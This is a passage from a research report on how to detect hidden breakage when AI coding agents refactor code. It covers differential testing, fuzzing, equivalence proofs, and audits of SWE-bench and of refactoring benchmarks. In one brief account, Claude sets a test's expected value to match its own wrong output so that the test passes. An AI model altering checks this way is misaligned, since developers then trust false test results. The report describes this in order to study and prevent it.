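| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The column for correct patches measures whether tests accept correct code, which a mutation score does not. A test that fails on every new version of a program would detect every mutant, but it would be useless for judging refactorings. In the billing system, a test might require `get_rate` to raise a `KeyError`, and so reject an equally good version that raises `UnknownCurrency`. One test in the study, written for an issue in the web server Caddy, made this kind of mistake. It rejected a correct patch because it required an error when a certain setting was empty, which the issue did not specify. It also ignored the order of a list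 of addresses, and so accepted a patch that the official tests reject for getting the order wrong.

These patches are more realistic than planted bugs, but the percentages do not show how often a test would catch an agent's next mistake. Lu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and kept at most 128 wrong patches per task, so a common mistake may count no more than one made only once. They also left out tasks whose bugs most models could easily reproduce.

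A more basic difficulty for measuring hidden breakage is that patches in the collection count as wrong only if they failed the official tests. A patch that broke something those tests don't check therefore counts as correct, and a new test that exposed the fault would lose marks for rejecting it.

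## How can the old code be used to check the new?

A refactoring is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, so the old program can supply the expected results for testing the new one. When a developer adds a feature, no existing program can do this, and someone has to decide what each test should expect. A differential test needs only a situation x. It runs the old program P and the new program P′ in that situation and compares B(P, x) with B(P′, x). An evaluator can therefore notice that one version sent an invoice and the other didn't, without knowing what the invoice should contain.

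### Recording the old program's output

The simplest method is to record the old program's output and compare the new program's output with it. In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers describes how to do this for code that nobody fully understands. The programmer writes a test with a dummy expected value, runs it, and copies the real output from the error message into the test. In one example, a function that strips HTML-like tags turns `<>` into an empty string. The test records that result whether or not it is a bug. Feathers once removed what looked like a bug, and users complained because they relied on it.

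For the billing system, an evaluator could run the invoice job on 1,000 stored invoices before the agent starts, save the customers and amounts, and run the job again after the agent finishes. Any invoice in an unlisted currency would be missing from the second run, so comparing the two runs would reveal the problem without anyone having written a test for that case.

The tests' expected values must come from the old program, not the agent. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026) describes how a maintainer of this monitoring software used agents to replace its scripting engine. In that project, Claude sometimes set a test's expected value to match its own wrong output, so the test passed. An evaluator can prevent this by recording the old program's outputs before the agent's first edit and storing them where the agent cannot change them.

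### Running both versions side by side

A recording covers only the inputs that someone chose beforehand. If both versions of the code are available, an evaluator can keep trying new inputs on both. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes how a team at the computer company DIGITAL fed randomly generated programs to several C compilers and investigated whenever the results differed. McKeeman also recommends the method for replacing an old compiler with a new one, since users expect the new one to behave the same way.

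Developers have since used this method to check large changes by agents. The SkyWalking project changed about 77,000 lines in five weeks and required the old and new engines to give identical results on more than 1,290 expressions. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) reports using Claude Code and Codex to translate part of a browser's JavaScript engine from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust. The two versions had to produce identical bytecode, the low-level instructions that the engine runs. Kling found no regressions in 65,359 tests, and also browsed the web with both versions running in step. Ladybird (2026) kept a setting that lets developers repeat this comparison.

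Such a strict comparison can reveal differences that never appear on screen, but it limits how much the code can change. To match the old bytecode, the Rust version had to imitate details of the C++ version's internal design. Most refactorings need a looser comparison at the boundary where behaviour matters.

The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, relied on existing tests instead. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that agents translated 535,496 lines from the language Zig. The whole test suite, with over a million individual checks, passed on all six platforms, yet the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always evaluates its argument, whereas Rust's `debug_assert!` skips it in release builds, so any work done inside the argument is skipped too. The regressions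 show that a very large test suite can miss many faults, but not that comparing versions would have worked better, because Bun is far larger than the other two projects.

### Generating inputs

Comparing versions removes the need to write expected answers, but someone still has to supply inputs. A compiler rejects random characters before most of its code has run, so McKeeman's team built inputs at seven levels of quality, from random characters up to valid programs that print enough results to compare. When a generated program exposed a difference, another tool repeatedly deleted or simplified parts of it, keeping each change that preserved the difference. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few.

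McKeeman also warned about "forgotten inputs" such as command-line options and configuration files. The first test with generated options revealed a compiler that could not compile its own header files. In the invoice job, the forgotten input is the `lookup` setting. If the test configuration doesn't set it to `rate`, the job never calls `get_rate`, and no choice of invoices will expose the fault.

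Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, February 2026) used it to measure how often language models change what code does when they refactor it. The study took all 164 Python tasks in HumanEval and 100 each from MBPP and APPS, for a total of 364. HumanEval and MBPP consist of single functions, and APPS of short programs. Six models each tried to make every piece of code faster and, separately, simpler. Dristi and Dwyer told the models to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely.

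This produced 4,368 refactorings. The researchers removed those that timed out or did not compile, which left 3,538. Each task had rules describing valid inputs, which GPT-4 had drafted and people had checked for an earlier study. A fuzzer then generated 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each program. A refactoring counted as not equivalent if its output differed from the original code's on any input.

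| Benchmark | Existing tests per task | Refactorings analysed | Not equivalent | Of those, passed every existing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 (22.4%) |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 (26.4%) | 202 (21.7%) |

The share of rewrites that were not equivalent to the original code was 18.6% for GPT-4o, 21.7% for Olmo-3, 22.0% for Qwen-2.5-Coder, 26.2% for CodeLlama, 34.2% for StarChat2 and 35.1% for Codestral. Simplifying code changed its behaviour about as often as speeding it up did, although simplifying sounds safer.

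The existing tests therefore missed about one in five of the faulty refactorings. A reviewer would instead want to know what share of the refactorings that pass the tests are faulty. That share is 202 out of 2,807, or about 7%, if the 2,605 refactorings that matched the original on every generated input also passed the existing tests. More tests alone did not help much, since APPS has seven times as many per task as MBPP, but its tests missed a slightly larger share of the faulty refactorings.

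None of these percentages applies directly to whole repositories. The models were given all the code they were changing, so their mistakes did not come from a partial view. In a repository, an agent can also break callers it has not read. But the models could not run anything or correct their mistakes, and all six are well behind the best models of late 2026. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that failure rates would be higher in larger codebases, because the APPS programs had the highest rate, but the benchmarks differ in more than size.

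Checking was also easier than it would be in a repository, because each piece of code took an input and produced an output. The invoice job, by contrast, needs a configuration, stored invoices and somewhere to send them.

### Automating the comparison

*DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, October 2026), by the same researchers, removes much of the manual work. A language model writes a generator that turns random bytes into valid inputs. For a binary search, it produces sorted lists and a target that is sometimes in the list and sometimes not. The tool checks that the old program accepts the inputs and has the model repair the generator if necessary. A fuzzer then looks for inputs that run code not yet reached in either version. By default, it stops at 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds.

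The researchers tested DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs. Among the pairs that behaved differently on the benchmarks' own tests, DIFUZZI detected every difference caused by a single planted bug. It also detected 92% of the differences between independently written programs, compared with 51% to 82% for language models that only read the two programs. Every counterexample DIFUZZI reported was genuine, because the tool had run both programs on that input and got different results. Up to 28% of the counterexamples from Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were false, as were 89% of those from Qwen 2.5 Coder.

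Reading is also unreliable on real refactorings. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, researchers removed one behavioural check from finished refactorings and asked agents to verify the work. Agents restored the check in all 36 sessions where code had only moved to a new file. In a 2,782-line rewrite, they restored checks from the old program in only 8 of 51 sessions.

DIFUZZI makes it practical to test far more small refactorings, but it gives no new estimate of how often models break them. It also needs code that runs on its own and compares only return values or printed output, so it would not work on the billing system. On `get_rate`, it would report a difference for every unlisted currency, which is what the change is meant to produce. On the invoice job, it would find no difference, because the job returns nothing in either version. The evaluator has to replace `send` with a stand-in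 that records each invoice, then compare the lists from the old and new versions.

Generated inputs would then find the fault quickly. If `RATES` lists 150 currencies, it lacks over 99% of the possible three-letter codes, so nearly any random code would expose the skipped invoice.

### Replaying real inputs

Inputs from real use are often harder to obtain but include combinations that nobody would think to generate. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) calls production data the only true test of whether a rewritten system matches the old one. The Scientist library runs the old and new code on the same live request, logs any difference and returns the old result to the user, even if the new code crashes.

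GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes how engineers compared the results of old and new code when replacing the code that merges changes on the site. They first ran both versions on 1% of requests, fixed the problems they found over four days, and increased the share to 100%. The final run lasted 24 hours without a mismatch. The whole experiment compared tens of millions of merges.

How many inputs are enough depends on how rare the fault is. If a share p of inputs expose it, the chance that n independently drawn inputs all miss it is

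(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 12 of the 1,000 recorded invoices use an unlisted currency, so p = 0.012. A sample of 100 misses the fault with probability 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 30%. An evaluator needs a sample of 249 invoices to bring that below 5%. Replaying all 1,000 would certainly expose the fault, but so would replaying one invoice in each recorded currency, with far fewer runs.

Comparing the old and new versions of a whole system can also expose damage that the person making the change did not know to look for. For *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han (2019) surveyed 117 engineers at Google, many of whom used differential testing for this purpose. One engineer working on Search ran the old and new versions together to check that a change had not affected any of more than 100 other features. This is a considerable advantage for an agent that has seen only part of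 the code, because nobody has to list the invoice job as a caller if the comparison covers every invoice the billing system sends.

The engineers' most common complaint was slow runs, with 66 mentions, and around 50 complained of unreliable results. Most teams that sampled their data used simple methods, such as taking random records or the first 1%, which can easily miss records in a rare currency.

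### Telling breakage from other differences

Two correct versions can produce different outputs because they run at different times or use random numbers. GitHub's first comparisons produced many mismatches because the old and new code created each merge at slightly different times. Passing the same time to both fixed this. Similarly, giving both versions the same random seed prevents mismatches from random numbers if they draw those numbers in the same order.

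Sometimes an evaluator cannot control the source of the variation. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) handles this by sending each request to the new version and to two copies of the old one. If the old copies disagree with each other about as often as the new version disagrees with the old, the tool treats the difference as noise. It needs many requests because the two old copies can agree by chance. If a field is randomly true or false, for example, then on average a quarter of requests will show the old copies agreeing and the new version differing from both. The method can still miss a regression in a part of the output that already varies a lot.

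Running a program twice is risky when it affects the outside world. If both versions of the invoice job ran normally, customers could receive two invoices. In CIO's *GitHub's Scientist puts Ruby rewrites to the test*, GitHub's Jesse Toth warned against using Scientist when both versions of the code write to the same database. The usual remedy is to give each version its own copy of the data and replace outside services with stand-ins that return stored replies and record each request. If the new version makes a request with no stored reply, that is a difference worth examining.

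Intended differences cause more trouble because they can hide unintended ones. Gulzar and colleagues note that when a change affects every output, engineers may overlook the one difference caused by a bug. In the billing system, the evaluator can avoid this by comparing invoices instead of what `get_rate` returns. If the output itself should change, the evaluator can describe the expected change in advance and have the comparison report any other differences.

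The old program can also be wrong. At GitHub, two mismatches were caused by bugs in Git, the older software. In one, Git reported the number of conflicts in a file through an exit code that keeps only the remainder after division by 256. A file with 768 conflicts gave a remainder of zero, so Git treated the merge as successful, while the new code correctly reported a conflict. An evaluator should record this as a change in behaviour and decide separately whether it is an improvement. If both versions share a bug, the comparison shows no difference, which is the right result for a refactoring.

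Comparing the old and new code can still miss breakage on inputs nobody tries. Recorded data covers only what has already happened, and generators miss cases their designers did not foresee. It helps to combine the two and measure which parts of the impact set the inputs reach. An evaluator can also have an agent search for inputs on which the old and new code behave differently.

### Can anyone prove that two programs behave alike?

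No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. To see why, take any program Q and compare these two functions:

```python
def old():
    return 0

def new():
    run(Q)          # ignore Q's output and errors
    return 0
```

The two programs behave alike only if Q eventually stops. A procedure that could always tell whether two programs are equivalent could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) points out that any general method for finding differences must be unsound or incomplete, so it will sometimes give a wrong answer or none.

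It is still possible to check whether many particular pairs of programs are equivalent. For code that has no loops and uses numbers of a fixed size, a tool can translate both versions into logic and use a solver to search for an x where P(x) differs from P′(x). Any such x is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the two versions agree on every input. Loops are harder because they may repeat any number of times. A tool can check up to a fixed number of repetitions, or someone can supply a statement that remains true after each repetition and use it to prove equivalence for any number of them.

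Attempting a proof can reveal an unnoticed assumption. For example, one of the three callers that the billing agent updated correctly behaves as before when a currency has a numerical rate and when the currency is missing from `RATES`. But when the currency is in the table with a stored rate of `None`, the behavior changes. The old caller used the default rate, while the new `get_rate` returns `None` without raising an exception, so the updated caller continues without a rate. The refactoring is safe only if the table never contains `None`, and nobody can establish that from these functions alone.

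Dristi and Dwyer wrote in October 2026 that formal proofs of equivalence do not scale, mainly because they require expert labour. Language models can now do much of that labour, which makes proofs practical for more code. It is less clear how far this extends to proving that two versions of a large system behave alike. A proof that a program never crashes, for instance, covers only one version, and the refactored invoice job would meet that standard while skipping invoices.

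A proof of equivalence also covers only the code and assumptions it is given. The billing agent could correctly prove that its three updated callers behave as before, assuming the table contains no `None`. The invoice job would still fail, because the agent would not have known to include it in the proof.

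## Do benchmarks based on fixing issues miss hidden breakage?

Most published scores for coding agents come from SWE-bench and its successors, which ask agents to fix issues. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* overstates what the tests show when it says that if the pass-to-pass tests pass, the edit "has not inadvertently broken unrelated sections of the codebase". Researchers have since found many passing patches that broke something. It is harder to say how common these patches are, because most audits count regressions together with other faults, and the same benchmarks also fail some correct patches.

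### How the benchmarks choose tasks and tests

Each of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench comes from a pull request that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. The agent does not see those tests. To score a patch, the benchmark runs only the test files that the pull request changed.

Some issues in the original SWE-bench were too vague to solve, and some tests had little to do with their issue. OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, three developers to each, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

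Most Verified tasks need only small edits. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the reviewers expected an experienced engineer to finish 39% of the tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% in 15 minutes to an hour. The reference patches change an average of five lines in the first group and 14 in the second. Sam-Bodden's experiment used 70 Verified tasks that change two or more files, so at most 86% of the 500 tasks change only one. Bug fixes make up 87% of the benchmark and refactorings only 4%, or about 20 tasks.

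A small edit can still break distant code, as the one-line change to `get_rate` did. But a typical bug fix changes how a function handles one case, and most callers can use it as before, whereas a refactoring often changes something that callers depend on. Verified therefore probably gives agents fewer chances to break distant code than a set of refactoring tasks would.

SWE-bench Pro has larger tasks, in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. Its reference patches average 107 lines across four files, according to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

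### Three ways a passing patch can be faulty

Suppose an issue reports that the invoice job crashes when a customer has no address. One agent's patch stops the crash for new customers but not for existing ones, so the fix is incomplete. Another stops the crash by skipping a step that also records sales tax, so the job no longer records that tax. A third fixes the crash and breaks nothing, but it copies 50 lines that the maintainers would have wanted the agent to reuse.

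All three patches might pass the benchmark's tests, but only the one that loses the sales tax causes a regression. An audit that counts "incorrect" or "unacceptable" patches therefore doesn't show how many cause regressions unless it also sorts them by fault.

### Running the tests that the benchmark leaves out

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that three agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified tasks and that passed the benchmark's tests. They ran every test file in each project and looked for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's. After they excluded unreliable tests and tests of coding style, 68 patches (7.8%) still failed at least one test.

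In one of these, the issue concerned how Django encodes session data in an older format. The agent's version passed the benchmark's tests, but another test showed that it did not work with Django's existing function for decoding that format. An agent that edits an encoder or decoder needs to know what format the matching function uses.

Wang and colleagues treat all 68 as regressions. The benchmark missed them because it runs just a few test files, but anyone who ran the full test suite would have seen a failure. They are hidden breakage only for a reviewer who also runs just a few test files.

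The researchers then looked for differences that the existing tests missed. Their tool, PatchDiff, records which functions the tests call on the way to the changed code and selects up to ten of them for each patch. It uses GPT-4o-mini to write tests that pass with one of the two patches and fail with the other. PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and the full test suites had caught only 45 of these. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand.

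| Judgement | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: broke existing behaviour | 11 |
| Wrong: fixed the issue only in part | 6 |
| Wrong: made an unrelated change in behaviour | 3 |
| Wrong: contained a plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

One of the 11 regressions was in SymPy. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because a check wrongly flagged their coordinates as imaginary. The agent stopped the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it should have rejected.

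Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed the full test suite. If the sample is representative, about 4% of all 877 patches were wrong but passed every existing test, with a sampling error range of about 2% to 7%. This is the study's closest figure to a rate of hidden breakage, but it may include partial fixes as well as regressions, and it excludes the uncertain patches.

Across all kinds of error, the researchers estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, which raised the agents' resolve rates by about six percentage points. If every uncertain patch were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

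PatchDiff can also miss hidden breakage because it selects only functions that an existing test calls directly. If no test ran the invoice job, PatchDiff would not write one for it.

### Writing new tests for the requested fix

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) audited the December 2024 leaderboards for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. GPT-4o read each issue and its original tests, chose where new tests belonged, and wrote them. When an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results on the new tests, two researchers checked whether the original tests were too weak.

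They found 345 wrong patches that the benchmarks had counted as passing, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. Of those in Verified, the new tests exposed 92 and repairing the program that reads the test logs exposed 79, with a small overlap. That program had misread test names when a log entry ran over two lines, so the benchmark could fail to count tests it had run.

The total of 345 patches is a poor guide to breakage because it does not separate regressions from failed fixes. In the paper's main example, the issue was a request for the plotting library seaborn to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both columns at once. An agent's patch passed this test but raised an error when only one column had missing values, so the fix was incomplete.

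*SWE-ABS* describes a more aggressive audit, with GPT-5 writing the tests in two stages:

1. The model received the issue, the reference patch and its tests, and wrote further tests. It then tried to remove any requirement that applied only to the developer's particular solution. A program analysis listed the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model added tests for any that no test had run.
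2. The model wrote faulty versions of the reference patch that still passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each version was relevant to the issue and whether it really behaved differently. GPT-5 then wrote tests to reject the faulty versions and loosened tests that had rejected equivalent ones.

The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The leading entry, an agent called TRAE running Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The benchmark's own tests also missed planted bugs.

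Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and most of the others to mishandled types or boundary values. A regression could fall under several of these categories, so the 19.8% cannot be treated as a breakage rate.

The distinction matters for one task, which involved refactoring Django's PostgreSQL client to pass the database password through an environment variable. Environment variables have to be text, and 25 passing patches left out the developer's conversion to text, so they would fail if someone had configured the password as a number. If the old client accepted numeric passwords, those patches contain a regression that the original tests missed. Otherwise, the new test requires something that never worked before. Running the old client with a numeric password would show which is true.

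Like PatchDiff, both audits concentrate on code near the fix. UTBoost adds tests in up to three files that a model picks after reading the issue. The program analysis in SWE-ABS covers only the function or class that the patch edits, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss dependencies between modules.

### What maintainers reject

In a March 2026 study, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches for 95 Verified tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers, who decide what goes into these projects, did not know who or what had written each patch.

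The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rates, and they would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

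The rejected half of the patches were not necessarily all broken. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not do what the issue asked, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. METR shows the breakdown in a chart but gives no number for rejections over broken code. When it compares models, it mostly discusses code quality, on which GPT-5, for instance, did substantially worse than the Claude models.

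Even an exact count of these rejections would probably be too low. METR defined them as cases where a patch touches unrelated code and causes breakages. The billing agent's change would not fit that definition, because it broke the invoice job without touching it. The maintainers also could not run the tests, so they would have had to remember the invoice job while reading the changes to notice the problem.

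The study is also limited as a measure of agents' ability because each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to review comments, which a human contributor would normally have.

### Correct patches that fail the tests

The errors described so far make agents look better than they are, but benchmarks can also make them look worse when a test requires a detail that isn't in the issue.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. The tests accepted only one particular implementation in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for features that the issue did not request in 18.8%. For example, one test file for the code checker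 pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails immediately.

OpenAI chose these tasks because its model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and some of the 362 tasks OpenAI did not choose may also be faulty.

The same audit found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some reference patches from memory, so results on Verified may also understate how often these models would break an unfamiliar project.

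OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The 30% includes some faults that lower scores and others that raise them. Strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions cause correct patches to fail, while weak tests let incomplete ones pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both figures cover tests that check too little of the requested feature, not tests that miss damage elsewhere.

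A newer study suggests that overly strict tests are common throughout both benchmarks. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable fix would fail. In November 2026, they reported flagging 23% of tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro. On a separate set of tasks classified using earlier evidence, the two models flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones.

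The top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard resolved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. To check whether strict tests were partly responsible for the gap, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed, which would add 33 to 60 tasks to each entry's total.

METR found much less of this problem. Of 27 issues, only one had a patch that the benchmark failed but METR's maintainers accepted, although METR had not chosen the issues at random. In May 2026, Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, reported both kinds of error in a sample of 30 Pro tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, an AI judge concluded that Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

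### Why more tests can make a score less accurate

A patch has to pass every test, so adding a test can lead to more rejected patches but never fewer. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a new rejection is reliable evidence of a faulty patch only if the added test expects the right result.

Suppose 80 of 100 patches are correct. The original tests reject four of the correct patches and accept ten of the 20 wrong ones. An evaluator then adds a test that rejects six of those ten wrong patches but also four more correct ones.

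| | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 4 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86% |
| With the added test | 8 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76% |

The added test catches more than half of the faults that used to get through, but it moves the score from six points too high to four points too low. The score falls by ten points even though the test catches only six more faults.

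This happened in SWE-ABS, where the researchers checked their new tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required something specific to the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out all 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 (19.8%) to 1,683 (15.2%).

Loosening tests can let wrong patches pass. When Aggarwal and Hu forced Claude to loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the previously failed patches passed. Some of those were presumably wrong, so the 61% that passed on flagged tasks probably include wrong patches too.

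Evaluators can check for both errors by running the new tests on sets of correct and wrong patches, as Lu and colleagues did. The correct patches should solve the problem in different ways, because patches that all resemble the developer's solution will not reveal a test that accepts only that kind of solution.

### When a difference is not an error

The reference patch is a convenient test oracle, but it shows only one acceptable solution. One uncertain case in the PatchDiff study involved an issue with the plotting library matplotlib, which could not save certain figures to a file. The agent's patch discarded the figure's link to its display window when saving and left it empty on loading. The developer's patch kept the link available. The issue did not specify which behavior was right, and the researchers could not tell.

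Of the four patches they judged correct, two differed from the reference only because the developer had also made a change unrelated to the issue. The other two differed only on inputs the program was never meant to accept.

Wu and colleagues describe a similar result from an older study of Java patches. Automatically generated tests found differences in 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Ten of those 16 labels were wrong, and the other six differences were false alarms. Looking for differences is therefore a good way to find patches that need inspection, but a difference doesn't always mean the patch is wrong.

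An audit can remove some of this doubt by counting only the cases in which the old program and the developer's version behave the same way but the agent's version behaves differently.

### Counting only regressions

Zhang, Xu and colleagues studied SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built similarly to SWE-bench, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026). Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, produced 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if two models from different companies judged it incorrect and a script confirmed a regression. The script had to give the same output on the original code and with the reference patch, but a different output with the agent's patch.

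By this standard, 26.1% of the passing patches had broken something. In one example, a patch to the data library pandas passed every test but ignored an existing option called `into`. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 had at least one patch that caused a regression, so the regressions were not confined to a few badly tested tasks.

This is the most direct evidence that tests for fixing issues miss breakage. It excludes incomplete fixes, unwelcome code, and differences from the developer's solution that are not faults. It may also miss regressions, because the researchers could not determine whether another 37.3% of the patches were correct.

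The exact rate is less certain. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, and one agreed with the verdict on 10 of them, the other on 12. If that held for the whole set, the rate would be between 17% and 21%, but 15 patches are too few for a precise estimate. A model with nine billion parameters is also far weaker than the agents most developers use in late 2026, and stronger models may break less.

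The benchmarks do miss breakage, but the figures from PatchDiff and SWE-Gym measure different things. PatchDiff's 4% covers several kinds of error that a project's full test suite missed. SWE-Gym's 26.1% covers only regressions, which the tests attached to each task missed, and a full suite might have caught some of them. Neither study examined what the agents had read before editing, so neither can show how many of the faults arose because an agent had seen only part of the code.

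## What do benchmarks built from refactoring tasks measure?

Benchmarks built from refactoring tasks mostly measure whether an agent finishes the restructuring, although these tasks probably give agents more chances than bug fixes do to break distant code. Their scores combine broken tests, leftover old code and work the agent never got to. A missed caller counts only if a test or a written criterion covers it.

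Six of these benchmarks appeared between March 2025 and August 2026. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) consists of small Java refactorings from open-source projects. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) use much larger ones in several languages. The refactoring part of *SWE Atlas* also builds on changes that real projects had accepted. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) and *Needle in the Repo* (NITR; Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use handwritten tasks, and the small codebases that NITR's tasks change were also written for the benchmark.

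| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Average files in reference patch | Source of tasks | Tests | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench | 100 | Python | 4.3 | Handwritten, for 9 projects | None that run the project | Structure of the edited code |
| SWE-Refactor | 1,099 | Java | 1.1 | Commits from 18 projects | The project's own | A tool that recognises the requested refactoring |
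| CodeTaste | 100 | 6 | 91.5 | Commits from 87 projects | The project's own, about 1,640 per task | About 81 rules per task on code patterns |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | 170 | 7 | 11.5 | Commits from 70 projects | The project's own, after expert review | None |
| SWE Atlas Refactoring | 70 | 6 | Not reported | Pull requests from 10 projects | About 18 per task, some of them new | About 17 written criteria per task |
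| NITR | 21 | C++ | Not reported | Handwritten, with their own codebases | Hidden tests of behaviour | Structure of the edited code |

(SWE Refactor Bench, despite its name, is a separate benchmark, which runs further checks on work that has passed its tests.)

Some of these tasks change the program's behaviour as well as its structure. Xu and colleagues used a program to discard commits that changed behaviour, and found none that had slipped through among 200 they inspected by hand. But in SWE-Bench ProMax, a model labelled 43.5% of the tasks as adding a feature and 41.2% as fixing a bug. In one task, the agent has to make a Gantt chart tool schedule by the hour instead of only by the day. The old program can't be a complete test oracle for a task like that, because some of its behaviour is supposed to change.

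### What the scores consist of

SWE-Refactor can separate two kinds of failure. The model receives a Java method, the refactoring to perform, the surrounding class, and information about which methods call the given method and which it calls. The result must compile and pass the project's tests. RefactoringMiner, a tool that compares the structure of the code before and after, must also find the requested refactoring. The results below, from February 2026, are for the two models that did best from a single prompt.

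| Outcome of 1,099 attempts | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 438 | 457 |
| Requested refactoring found, but build or tests failed | 198 | 217 |
| Build and tests passed, but requested refactoring not found | 99 | 97 |
| Failed both checks | 364 | 328 |

About 85% of each model's failures did not compile or failed a test, so a reviewer who ran the tests would have noticed them.

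Both models are old, and neither could run anything. GPT-5.1-Codex, working as an agent, completed 75.5% of a 200-task sample. It succeeded on 138 of the 167 tasks (82.6%) that asked for a single operation but only 13 of the 33 (39.4%) that combined two, such as extracting part of a method and moving it to another class. In most of its failures, it did only part of the task or performed a different refactoring.

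When one copy of GPT-4o-mini wrote code and another reviewed it, they sometimes produced empty methods. These compiled and passed every test, but RefactoringMiner rejected them. If the methods were supposed to do something, the tests missed a serious fault, even though the benchmark includes only code that at least one test runs.

GPT-5.2 in the OpenHands harness had the best result on SWE-Bench ProMax in August 2026, at 41.2%. The other 58.8% does not measure hidden breakage, because a task counts as failed only when a test fails. Many of those failures would be hard to overlook, because 113 of the 170 tasks use C, C++, Go, Java or Rust, where a call to a function that no longer exists normally stops the build.

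Some agents may also have stopped too early. GPT-5.2 resolved 21.8% of tasks in the simpler mini-SWE-agent harness, where it averaged 25 steps per task, and nearly twice as many in OpenHands, where it averaged 115. All six models tested date from early 2026 or before, so current agents may score much higher.

### Changes that do not reach every caller

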